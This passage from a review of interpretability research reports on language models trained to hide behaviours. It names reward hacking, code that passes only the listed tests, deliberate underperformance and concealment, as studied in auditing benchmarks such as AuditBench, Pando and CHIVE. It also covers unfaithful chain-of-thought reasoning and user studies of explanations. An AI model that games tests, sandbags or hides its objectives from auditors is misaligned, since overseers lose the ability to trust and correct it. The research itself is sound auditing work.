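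The picture tests, in which a network must recognise a shape on a textured background, have this problem too. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, about 95% of the attribution for a convolutional network fell inside the shape, compared with about 70% for a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network. The transformer may use the background more, or the methods may explain it less well, and telling which would require a separate test of the transformer.

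For text, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word, then measured how much of each method's attribution went to that word. In the version that responded most reliably, deleting words one at a time scored the maximum of 1.00, followed by Shapley sampling (0.67), LIME (0.37), Kernel SHAP (0.14) and Integrated Gradients (0.04). The order was the same in a less reliable version, but the top score was only 0.08. Integrated Gradients came last in both, although it had matched the known answers on many tables. The researchers suspect the cause is the straight path it follows between inputs, because a point halfway between two words has no meaning.

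### Shapes hidden in noise

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tested 16 methods on 64-by-64-pixel images, each containing a T-shaped or L-shaped block pattern, or both, against a noisy background. In the simplest task, a T in one corner means one class and an L in the opposite corner means the other. In harder tasks, the shapes move and rotate, or the class depends on whether the two shapes are both lighter or both darker than the background, as opposed to one lighter and one darker.

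No method was best in every test. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods designed to separate a signal from noise, did best when both shapes were always present in fixed positions, but worse when the shapes moved. When neighbouring background pixels were correlated, an edge filter that doesn't use the model at all beat nearly every method on two of the three non-linear tasks. Networks that classified about equally well could also get very different explanation scores.

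The answer key covers only the shapes, so scoring below an edge filter does not establish that the methods are worse at explaining networks. Clark and colleagues count highlighting the correlated background as an error, even if the network uses that background to cancel noise. They also acknowledge that a network may use only part of a shape.

A faithful explanation can score much lower when a network uses only part of a shape. In the simplest task, the key contains both shapes, which cover eight blocks of 64 pixels, or 512 pixels ignoring blurring. Suppose a network looks at just one block of the T. A faithful explanation gives importance to those 64 pixels and none to the rest. One of the paper's measures is the share of the 512 highest-ranked pixels that are in the key. The faithful explanation would score about 22% if ties were broken at random, while an explanation that highlighted both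 shapes would score 100%.

Both explanations score 100% on another measure, the share of all importance that falls inside the key. The faithful explanation no longer scores lower than the other, but it doesn't score higher either.

Building the network by hand avoids this problem. Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027), in *BEAM*, which they presented at a conference in August 2026, construct convolutional and transformer image classifiers for which they know each pixel's contribution. They found that methods:

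- explain pixels that support an output and pixels that count against it with unequal accuracy,
- highlight every instance of a concept even if only some of them affect the output,
- give wrong explanations of non-linear relationships, and
- fail to show that an input belongs to a class because something is absent.

The researchers decided which instances would count, so the second failure can't be explained by the network having learned something unexpected. This makes it stronger evidence against the methods than a low score on XAI-TRIS.

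### Circuits and variables in language models

Nobody can write a large language model by hand, so *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), mostly uses a causal test in place of a known answer. The benchmark uses four language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and its tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

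In the first track, a method has to find a circuit, a small set of connections that is enough for the task. The researchers patch everything outside the circuit with activations from a prompt that has a different answer. They then compute

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 when they patch everything and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. One of the two final scores averages the distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better.

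Random circuits scored about 0.7, where lower is better. The best method overall was a version of attribution patching that estimates the effect of each patch from gradients averaged along a path, as in Integrated Gradients. It scored between 0.00 and 0.22. Carrying out every patch exactly should in principle be more accurate, and it did best on GPT-2 (0.02), but it scored 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5.

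The benchmark also includes one small model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. Here the score is the chance that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5. The method that led the benchmark overall scored 0.71, and a closely related method scored 0.81. Exact patching, which did best on GPT-2, had the lowest score here, 0.28, compared with 0.44 for the random control. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it scored low because limited compute meant they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection separately.

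Three teams later submitted new circuit methods to a competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging several methods worked well, as did discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign from sample to sample. These methods matched or beat the earlier leaders on several tasks, but the paper gives no scores for them on the model with the known circuit.

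The second track asks where a model stores a particular variable. Suppose a model computes 17 + 25 by carrying a one. If we replace the carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is zero, the output should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted output. The averages over all layers for Gemma-2 include:

| Method | Position of the right answer | Right answer's letter | City's continent | Carried digit |
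|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 76 | 88 | 75 | 31 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 82 | 66 | 33 |
| Selected SAE features | 54 | 70 | 64 | 32 |
| The whole activation | 43 | 63 | 48 | 29 |

DAS searches for the directions in the activations that make the swaps work. It usually performed best, whereas SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. Mueller and colleagues note that this agrees with AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, in which SAEs performed poorly compared with simple methods for steering a model towards a concept.

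The comparison favours DAS in one respect, because DAS learns its directions from the variable that the researchers want to find. An engineer looking for an unsuspected fault has no such variable. The main attraction of SAEs is that they don't need one, but this test doesn't measure how well they find something new. It does show that, when the variable is known, choosing among SAE features works no better than choosing among neurons.

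The problem of the two answer keys recurs in the results for the carried digit. All the methods scored at chance on Gemma-2, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not carry a one at all. People add this way, but the model may have learned another procedure that gives the same sums. A low score can therefore mean either that the method failed or that the model has no carried digit to find.

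### How far the rankings carry over

The same method can lead one test and trail in another, as these examples show:

| Method | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Hand-built networks for interactions and AND (error 0.000) | Trigger word in a language model (0.04 out of 1) |
| VarGrad | Background bug, second key (0.98) | Background bug, first key (0.08) |
| Kernel SHAP | Weighted sum (error 0.000) | Cancellation (error 0.470) |
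| Exact patching | Circuit in GPT-2 (distance 0.02) | Known circuit (0.28, below chance) |

Some results agree across studies. Most methods can pick out a single visible signal when the test input contains it, but they have more trouble with blur and with the absence of a feature. The 2020 study confirmed that Guided Backprop is poor at revealing faults in a network's upper layers, as the earlier randomisation tests had suggested. In both language-model benchmarks, SAEs did not beat simpler alternatives when researchers already knew the concept.

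A method that finds a planted fault may still miss a natural one, because researchers plant faults that they can measure. Adebayo and colleagues used only networks in which adding the signal switched the predicted class at least 85% of the time, and each signal had a definite place in the picture. In the chest X-rays, by contrast, most image regions were each enough to identify the hospital, so no single region was the right answer. A natural fault may also be weak, depend on a combination of features or affect only a few people. Planted tests can also understate how well a method works, as when gradient methods did worse on the hand-built cancellation network than on trained ones.

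The bank's engineer can make a test with a planted fault more relevant by using her own model and data. She could lower the repayment labels for an invented district, retrain a copy of the model, and confirm that changing only the district changes the score. If her explanation method misses the district, she has little reason to trust it when it finds no fault in the real model. Finding the district would show that the method can detect a fault of that kind and size. It wouldn't show whether a colleague who didn't know about the district would find it with the same method. Pando, AuditBench and CHIVE address that question for language models by scoring the investigator instead of the explanation.

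## Testing whether explanations help an investigator of language models

An explanation tool is useful if an investigator does better with it than without it. The gain is called uplift:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

The case reports lacked this comparison, in which only the tool changes. It is hard to run with people, because someone who has found a fault can't search for it again without knowing what it is. Many researchers therefore use a language model as the investigator, since it can repeat the search as often as they like without remembering earlier attempts.

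In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train models, then trained it further to conceal this. Four teams of people with different access to the model then tried to discover its hidden objective, in an experiment known as an auditing game. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But four teams are too few to separate a tool's effect from its users' skill, and no team could play again once it knew the answer. Bricken and colleagues later replaced the teams with automated investigators, which could repeat the game, but they still tested the tools on only one model.

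### 56 models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger collection of models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They trained in each behaviour in two ways, using either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it (mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones) or 40,000 invented documents that describe it.

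Many of the resulting models described their behaviour when asked, so the team trained them to conceal it, again in two ways. One method used only examples of responses that reveal nothing, and the other also penalised responses that reveal the behaviour. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 test models.

The investigator was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the test model and set its instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it listed ten guesses, and the run was a success if another language model judged that any of them matched the hidden behaviour. Ten guesses make a lucky hit more likely, but every configuration had the same advantage. With 16 runs per model, each configuration had 896 runs. Some of the results were:

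| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, in batches | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, in batches | 53.2% |
| Completing a response that someone else began, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one input at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

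The three best tools are all black-box. In the batch versions, an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 inputs, runs the test model on them and returns the results. The techniques did not help when the investigator had to write each input itself, so the batches seem to account for the gain. Part of the gain may come from seeing more of the test model's output, because the 25,000-token limit excluded what the tools returned. Ordinary chat in batches of 100 would have been a useful control.

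Success also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Continuing raw text succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model that has learned about its own behaviour from documents will readily produce more such documents. A fault that arises in ordinary training probably has no set of documents describing it, so the 58.0% may be a poor guide to how well this tool would find such a fault.

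### Where white-box tools helped

Five of the tools were white-box tools: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On average they changed the success rate as follows:

| Behaviour planted with | Concealment trained with | Average change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Good and bad examples | −3.5 points |
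| Conversations | Good examples only | Less than 1 point |
| Conversations | Good and bad examples | −3.8 points |

These averages include steering towards honesty, which did badly in every group. In the first group it lowered the success rate by 11 points, so the other four tools must have raised it by about 11 points on average. The most helpful tools included activation oracles and steering in a direction derived from responses that begin with an admission. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little with any group.

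The one exception was one of the models that express scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's active features concerned regulation and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy. But the investigator succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two batch tools. The researchers had also used this model while tuning the tools, so it is not an independent test of them.

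None of the white-box tools helped find the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers. The batch tool that writes the user's next message found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the test models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracles read activations only from 50 fixed, general prompts. If none of those prompts mentioned Anthropic, the relevant activations may never have occurred. The comparison therefore favours the batch tools, which could adapt their inputs to a hint from the investigator.

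### Why useful tools went unused

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the investigator, for three reasons.

The investigator never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it one input at a time. When it could write the beginning of a response, it often chose words that the test model would probably have produced anyway. The batch tools removed the need for such decisions.

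Some tools distracted the investigator. When it read summaries of earlier test conversations, it asked the model about a third as many questions as it did with chat alone. It found the habit of deferring to users more often (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17) but the concern for animals less often (37, compared with 60). Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator then spent its time on those faults.

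In other cases the investigator had the evidence but did not reach the right conclusion. One test model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the listed test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A person who had seen such cheating before might have understood the clue. These success rates therefore measure a tool together with a particular investigator, and a better investigator could change the ranking.

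### Whether the test models showed their behaviours

An investigator can't find a behaviour that a test model doesn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues report that all 56 models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. They also found an unintended behaviour in some models, which finished a response and then invented a reply from the user. This happened because about 11% of the training pairs for one concealment method had a user's message in place of the response. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

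Requiring a test model to show a behaviour more strongly than the original model is a low bar. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used stricter criteria, which they preregistered (fixed in advance). On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, a test model had to show it more than half the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase over the original model had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. They checked 13 smaller AuditBench models, built from Qwen3-14B, and seven passed.

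The six that failed included the models meant to flatter users, defer to them, promote themselves and favour Russia's interests. A model could fail because it rarely showed the intended behaviour or because the original Qwen model showed it almost as often, as seems plausible for flattery. But the main AuditBench results come from the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, in which the investigator reliably found flattery and self-promotion. The failures are therefore a reason to be cautious about using the smaller models and to apply the same criteria to the larger ones, but they don't invalidate the main results.

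Kane and colleagues used the seven models to test a method that offers no explanation. They trained a small share of the adjustable parameters on examples related to a suspected behaviour and measured how quickly the model picked it up. When they trained 10–20% of these parameters, the test models picked up the behaviour clearly more readily than the original Qwen. An auditor needs to suspect a behaviour before she can use this method, but an explanation could give her that suspicion. The researchers haven't compared the method with other auditing tools in a realistic setting.

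### Separating the tool from what prompting reveals

Zhong and colleagues object that AuditBench doesn't limit how much an investigator can learn just by prompting. If a few well-chosen questions would reveal the behaviour, a white-box tool may seem to help only because it prompted the investigator to ask them. They call this the elicitation confounder and put a limit on how much a tool can add:

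accuracy gained ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here X is a new input, Y is the model's output for it, D is the set of examples the investigator has seen, V is the model's stated reason and W is the tool's output. I, the mutual information, measures how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already has X, D and V. If I is 0.005 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the tool can add at most √0.0025, or five percentage points. If the examples and the stated reason already reveal the whole rule, I is 0 and no tool can add anything. This limit applies to an investigator who makes perfect use of the information. A real investigator may overlook a pattern in the examples, and a tool could still help by pointing to it.

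Their benchmark, Pando, controls both sources of information. The investigator always sees the same ten randomly chosen examples for a given model. To control the reasons models state, the researchers trained one group of models to give true reasons and another to give false ones, and gave a third no training in giving reasons.

One of the decisions is whether to buy a car, given ten fields such as its brand, price and mileage. The rule is a random decision tree that uses one to four fields. The team trained 720 models, 20 for each combination of three kinds of decision, four sizes of tree and three kinds of stated reason. All are versions of Google's small Gemma-2-2B, and each had to follow its rule in more than 95% of test cases.

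The investigator consists of two language models. GPT-5.1 reads the ten examples and the output of one tool and writes down a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies this rule to the other 90 inputs. The figures are the percentage of those inputs on which it predicts the model's decision correctly:

| Information added to the ten examples | No trained reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
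| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching is a variant of the gradient that changes the rules for passing values back through the network. It gave the largest gain when the models had no trained reasons or false ones. True reasons were more useful than any white-box tool, and false reasons were slightly worse than none. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so the results for the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing are compatible with no effect.

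The investigator received either relevance patching or a true reason, never both, so the experiment does not show what relevance patching adds to a true reason. The advantage of relevance patching over the ten examples alone also depends on how well the investigator uses the examples. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that searches for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and combines their predictions by vote. Without access to the models' internals, it scored 77.1% when the models had no trained reasons and 78.5% when they had false ones, almost the same as relevance patching in the second case. The program had an advantage because Zhong and colleagues built in the fact that the rule is a decision tree. Even so, about two of the 4.7 points that relevance patching gained could have come from using the examples better.

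Relevance patching improved the investigator's identification of the right fields more than its accuracy. The researchers measured identification with F1, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that are named. F1 rose from 61.6% to 78.4% when the models had no trained reasons. Accuracy may have improved less because an investigator who knows that price matters must still work out the threshold. With rules that use four fields, relevance patching reached only 60.8% accuracy, compared with 57.2% from examples alone. It helped most when examples were scarce, leading by about ten points when the investigator had only three.

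### What the tools were measuring

To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues turned each tool's output into a score for every field and asked what made the scores vary. Suppose a tool gives "brand" 9 and "colour" 2 in every model, whatever the rule is. All the variation then comes from differences between the fields, so the investigator can't learn anything about the decision from the scores. If another tool gives a field 1 when the rule uses it and 0 otherwise, nearly all the variation comes from the rule.

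The analysis covered 80 car-buying models and the five fields with two possible values. The figures show the share of the variation in the scores that each factor explains, with the rule's share measured after accounting for the field and its value:

| Method | Which field it is | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
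| Sparse-autoencoder features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens mostly showed that the model was processing a field, which an investigator could already see in the prompt. Gradients measure how the output responds to a field, so it makes sense that they followed the rule more closely. The result for sparse autoencoders is harder to interpret because the researchers assigned a feature to a field only if the feature's description mentioned that field. They would have missed a feature that mattered to the decision but had a poor description.

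The research team also had a coding agent try to improve these methods. It tested 78 variants in about 25 hours, and none beat relevance patching by more than one or two points of accuracy. This result makes it less likely that the other tools failed only because of clumsy prompts, although an agent that works by adjusting existing methods may be unlikely to invent a very different one.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

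AuditBench and Pando use planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to know whether tools help with behaviours that nobody planted. In August 2026 they presented CHIVE, a procedure that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause.

Their main example is the program function whose range Gemma-3-27B usually got wrong until the investigator renamed its parameters. The function, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random number by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so for 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, not 2 to 9 as Gemma usually claimed. When the investigator renamed only one parameter, Gemma was right more than 80% of the time, so it takes both names to produce the error reliably. With the names "upper" and "lower", Gemma was wrong 57% of the time. It was still wrong 73% of the time when the investigator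 added a comment explaining what the parameters do.

For each edit, the team wrote a claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. For example, renaming both parameters lowered the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit counts as true.

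A predictor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. All three only read activations. The figures below are AUCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
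|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped, and two made Gemini perform clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, with more or fewer tool calls, and on 4,433 claims that included those with vague causes. It also did not change when another language model searched overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools.

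The tools did affect the predictor's answers, but mostly by making it more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one, so its overall accuracy changed little.

In one failure, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video platform Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one. After reading them, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. It had leaned towards the right answer when it had read only the conversation. The descriptions may have been accurate about the activations,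 but they did not show where the name came from.

Karvonen and colleagues excluded every tool that intervenes on the prompt or the model, because making the edit gives the answer directly and steering or activation patching nearly does. They also did not test gradient attribution, the only kind of white-box tool that helped in Pando. The experiment therefore counts against three ways of reading activations, but not against white-box tools in general.

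### Tools as a source of ideas

Defenders of explanation methods often say that they are better at suggesting causes than at deciding between them. Similarly, the best argument for these methods in the case reports is that they can reveal a cause nobody had suspected. Karvonen and colleagues ran a small test of this claim, using four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a language model replied in Russian to an English prompt because its training data included translated prompts with untranslated replies.

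They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older language models and asked for five possible explanations. For each case and each model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six attempts out of ten. This suggests that an investigator could often have thought of the cause without the tool. But there were only four cases, and people who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, so they could have unintentionally included helpful details. The test also didn't cover behaviours that nobody had noticed yet. A tool might help with those by showing the investigator where to look.

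### Why the benchmarks disagree

The three benchmarks gave investigators different tasks and different information:

| | AuditBench | Pando | CHIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Name an unknown behaviour | Predict decisions on new inputs | Predict whether an edit matters |
| Origin of the behaviour | Planted | Planted | Not planted |
| Information without the tool | As much chat as the investigator chose within its token limit | Ten examples | One conversation |
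| White-box tools that helped | Oracles and one kind of steering, on some models | Gradient and relevance patching | None |

Activation oracles helped in AuditBench but not in CHIVE. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves unusual content in its activations. If features about AI regulation are active when the prompt only asks about the model's goals, the investigator has a clue that isn't in the prompt. In the randomNum example, the cause is already in the prompt. An oracle output such as "names that suggest a range" adds little to what the predictor has already read, and doesn't show whether those names caused the error.

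If training on documents leaves the clearest traces, this would also explain why oracles helped most with AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour that way. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in their models, investigators and tasks. A direct test would have the same investigator look for both a planted and an unplanted behaviour in the same model.

The success of gradients in Pando fits the same account, because a gradient, unlike an activation alone, describes an effect on the output. But Pando's tasks suit gradients particularly well. Each model makes a yes-or-no decision, so there is a single score to attribute, and there are ten named fields to attribute it to. A long free-text answer has no such obvious score. Neither AuditBench nor CHIVE included gradient attribution, so we can't tell from these experiments whether its advantage would carry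 over to their tasks.

Sparse autoencoders are the only white-box tool that all three benchmarks tested in some form. They gave little or no overall uplift in any benchmark, although they clearly helped on one AuditBench model. Poor feature descriptions could explain these results, because each investigator saw the features only through their written labels. A single badly trained autoencoder can't explain them, since the benchmarks used different autoencoders on different language models.

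Black-box access is not always enough, although a black-box tool had the best result in AuditBench. A model that deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities can give an investigator thousands of unremarkable answers. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 auditing game, run by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was insufficient to identify such models.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are true

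In Pando, the most useful information was a true reason in the model's own words, which is also the easiest to get. But the researchers had trained those models to give true reasons, and we can't assume that a chatbot does the same.

A common way to test ordinary models is to plant a hint in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues added remarks such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)" to multiple-choice questions, and added users' opinions to stories about personal disputes. They ran each prompt with and without the hint to see whether it changed the answer, then asked the model to explain its answer. A faithful explanation should mention the hint if and only if it changed the answer.

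| Model | Mentions a hint that changed its answer | Mentions a hint that made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, disputes | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple choice | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, disputes | 0% | 0% |

The models mostly did not mention a hint that had changed their answer. The larger model did better on multiple-choice questions but never mentioned the user's opinion in the disputes, where an opinion's effect may be less obvious.

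The team then trained both models on explanations that CHIVE had produced for other behaviours. For the disputes, Qwen3-8B now mentioned the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where it had mattered, but also in 82% of those where it hadn't, so it had learned to mention the opinion without recognising when it had an influence. The larger model improved more, mentioning the opinion in 61% and 31% of these cases respectively. Measuring only how often the models admitted to using a hint would have made the training look very successful for both.

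Researchers can also test a model's stated reasons by checking whether they help others predict its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues had other language models predict the effects of prompt edits with and without the Qwen models' own explanations. Explanations from the untrained models did not improve the predictions. Those from the trained models helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. The researchers contrast this with Mayne and colleagues (2026), who found that models' explanations of their own answers did help others predict the models' behaviour. That study used classification decisions about structured tables, which are closer to a loan application than to an open conversation. The difference in task may explain the different results, though no study has yet compared the two directly.

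The team tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would change a model's behaviour. Each learned from data about itself and, in a separate version, from the same amount of data about the other. Qwen predicted its own behaviour no better than Llama did when both were trained on the same data about Qwen, and the same was true with the roles reversed. Other researchers have found such an advantage in the simpler setting with hints, so the question is still open for small models. This experiment provides little evidence about much larger ones.

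CHIVE investigated Qwen3-8B with its chain of thought switched on and found cases in which the chain of thought omitted the main cause of the model's behaviour. In one, the user asked the model to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning referred to the programme's popularity. When the investigator moved the title from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

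In another case, the user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model portrayed him as a peacemaker in 29 of 30 responses, and in 27 of them the reasoning text did not discuss how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the model portrayed the character as a peacemaker in only 3 of 30 responses. The researchers picked both examples by hand from one small model, so we can't infer from them how often reasoning text omits a decisive cause. But someone who read only the reasoning text would have had no reason to suspect the list position in the first case or the name in the second.

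## Experiments with human users

The investigators in those three benchmarks were language models, but the engineer, the applicant and the loan officer who reviews a refusal are people. Researchers have tested explanations on students, online workers, data scientists and doctors. An explanation that helps people with one task may be useless or even harmful for another, so the results can be interpreted only with the task in mind.

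### Five tasks

| Task | Example with the bank's model | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predict the model's score for a new applicant | Whether people have learned how the model behaves |
| Counterfactual simulation | Predict how a refused applicant's score would change with $4,000 less debt | Whether people know what an output depends on |
| Error detection | Pick out the wrong refusals | Whether people notice bad outputs |
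| Model choice | Choose which of two models will do better next year | Whether people can judge a model as a whole |
| Joint decision | Decide each application after seeing the model's recommendation | Whether people decide better with the model's help |

People can do well at one task and badly at another. Someone with the bank's formula can predict the refused applicant's score exactly, but wouldn't notice from the formula that the debt figure was out of date.

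Joint decisions can also improve while error detection gets worse. Suppose a model gives a loan officer 90 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones. Without explanations, she follows 72 of the right ones and overrules 6 of the wrong ones, so 78 of her 100 decisions are right. With explanations, she follows 84 of the right ones but overrules only 2 of the wrong ones, so 86 of her decisions are right.

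To separate these effects, researchers can ask for an answer before and after people see the model's, and compute two rates:

- relative AI reliance = how often people who were wrong at first switch to the model's right answer
- relative self-reliance = how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the model is wrong

In the example, the explanations would probably raise the first rate and lower the second.

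### Predicting what a model will do

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared five methods on both simulation tasks: LIME, anchors, prototypes (similar examples that the model has learned to compare inputs with), a series of edits to the input that leads to a different output, and a combination of all four. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000.

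The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples of the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for those new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an edited input, before and after seeing an explanation of the original output. Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the model was wrong half the time, so nobody could succeed in the forward test by just giving the true label.

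The figures show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations. The first two columns combine both tests and the last two combine both kinds of data:

| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
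| Edits to a different output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect one significant result on average even if no method worked. The margins of error were about 8 to 13 points, so the table doesn't establish a ranking. No group saw the examples twice without explanations, so practice may account for some of the gains, although the small changes for most methods suggest it didn't contribute much.

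One item shows how a correct explanation can fail to help. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The anchor was the word "bittersweet", meaning that reviews containing it would probably get the same rating. But the edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, so the anchor no longer applied. The model rated the edited review as negative, and only 7 of 13 responses predicted this correctly after participants saw explanations.

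In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or didn't. Everyone saw the same apartments and, for typical ones, the same predicted prices. In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. They did not follow it more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients, although on typical apartments everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

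### Ratings and trust

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had produced its output. The combination was among the highest-rated methods, but it did not clearly improve participants' predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct counterfactual prediction. The ratings were therefore at best a weak guide to which explanations had helped.

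Trust is a poor measure of an explanation's value because it is only desirable when the model is reliable. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. If a model is faulty, an explanation that raises trust in it makes its errors harder to catch.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an explanation dashboard and a conversational assistant. Both increased over-reliance, meaning that people followed the model when they shouldn't have. Participants who trusted the system more were better at accepting the model's right answers (higher relative AI reliance) but worse at rejecting its wrong ones (lower relative self-reliance).

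The same problem could be worse with language models because they can produce persuasive explanations for almost any answer. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports on a study in which language models' explanations could increase trust without increasing accuracy. This is a trade-press account, so it deserves less weight than the experiments described in detail here.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) noted that earlier experiments had mostly measured interpretability, trust and satisfaction, and that few had studied users' decisions.

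### Debugging by experts

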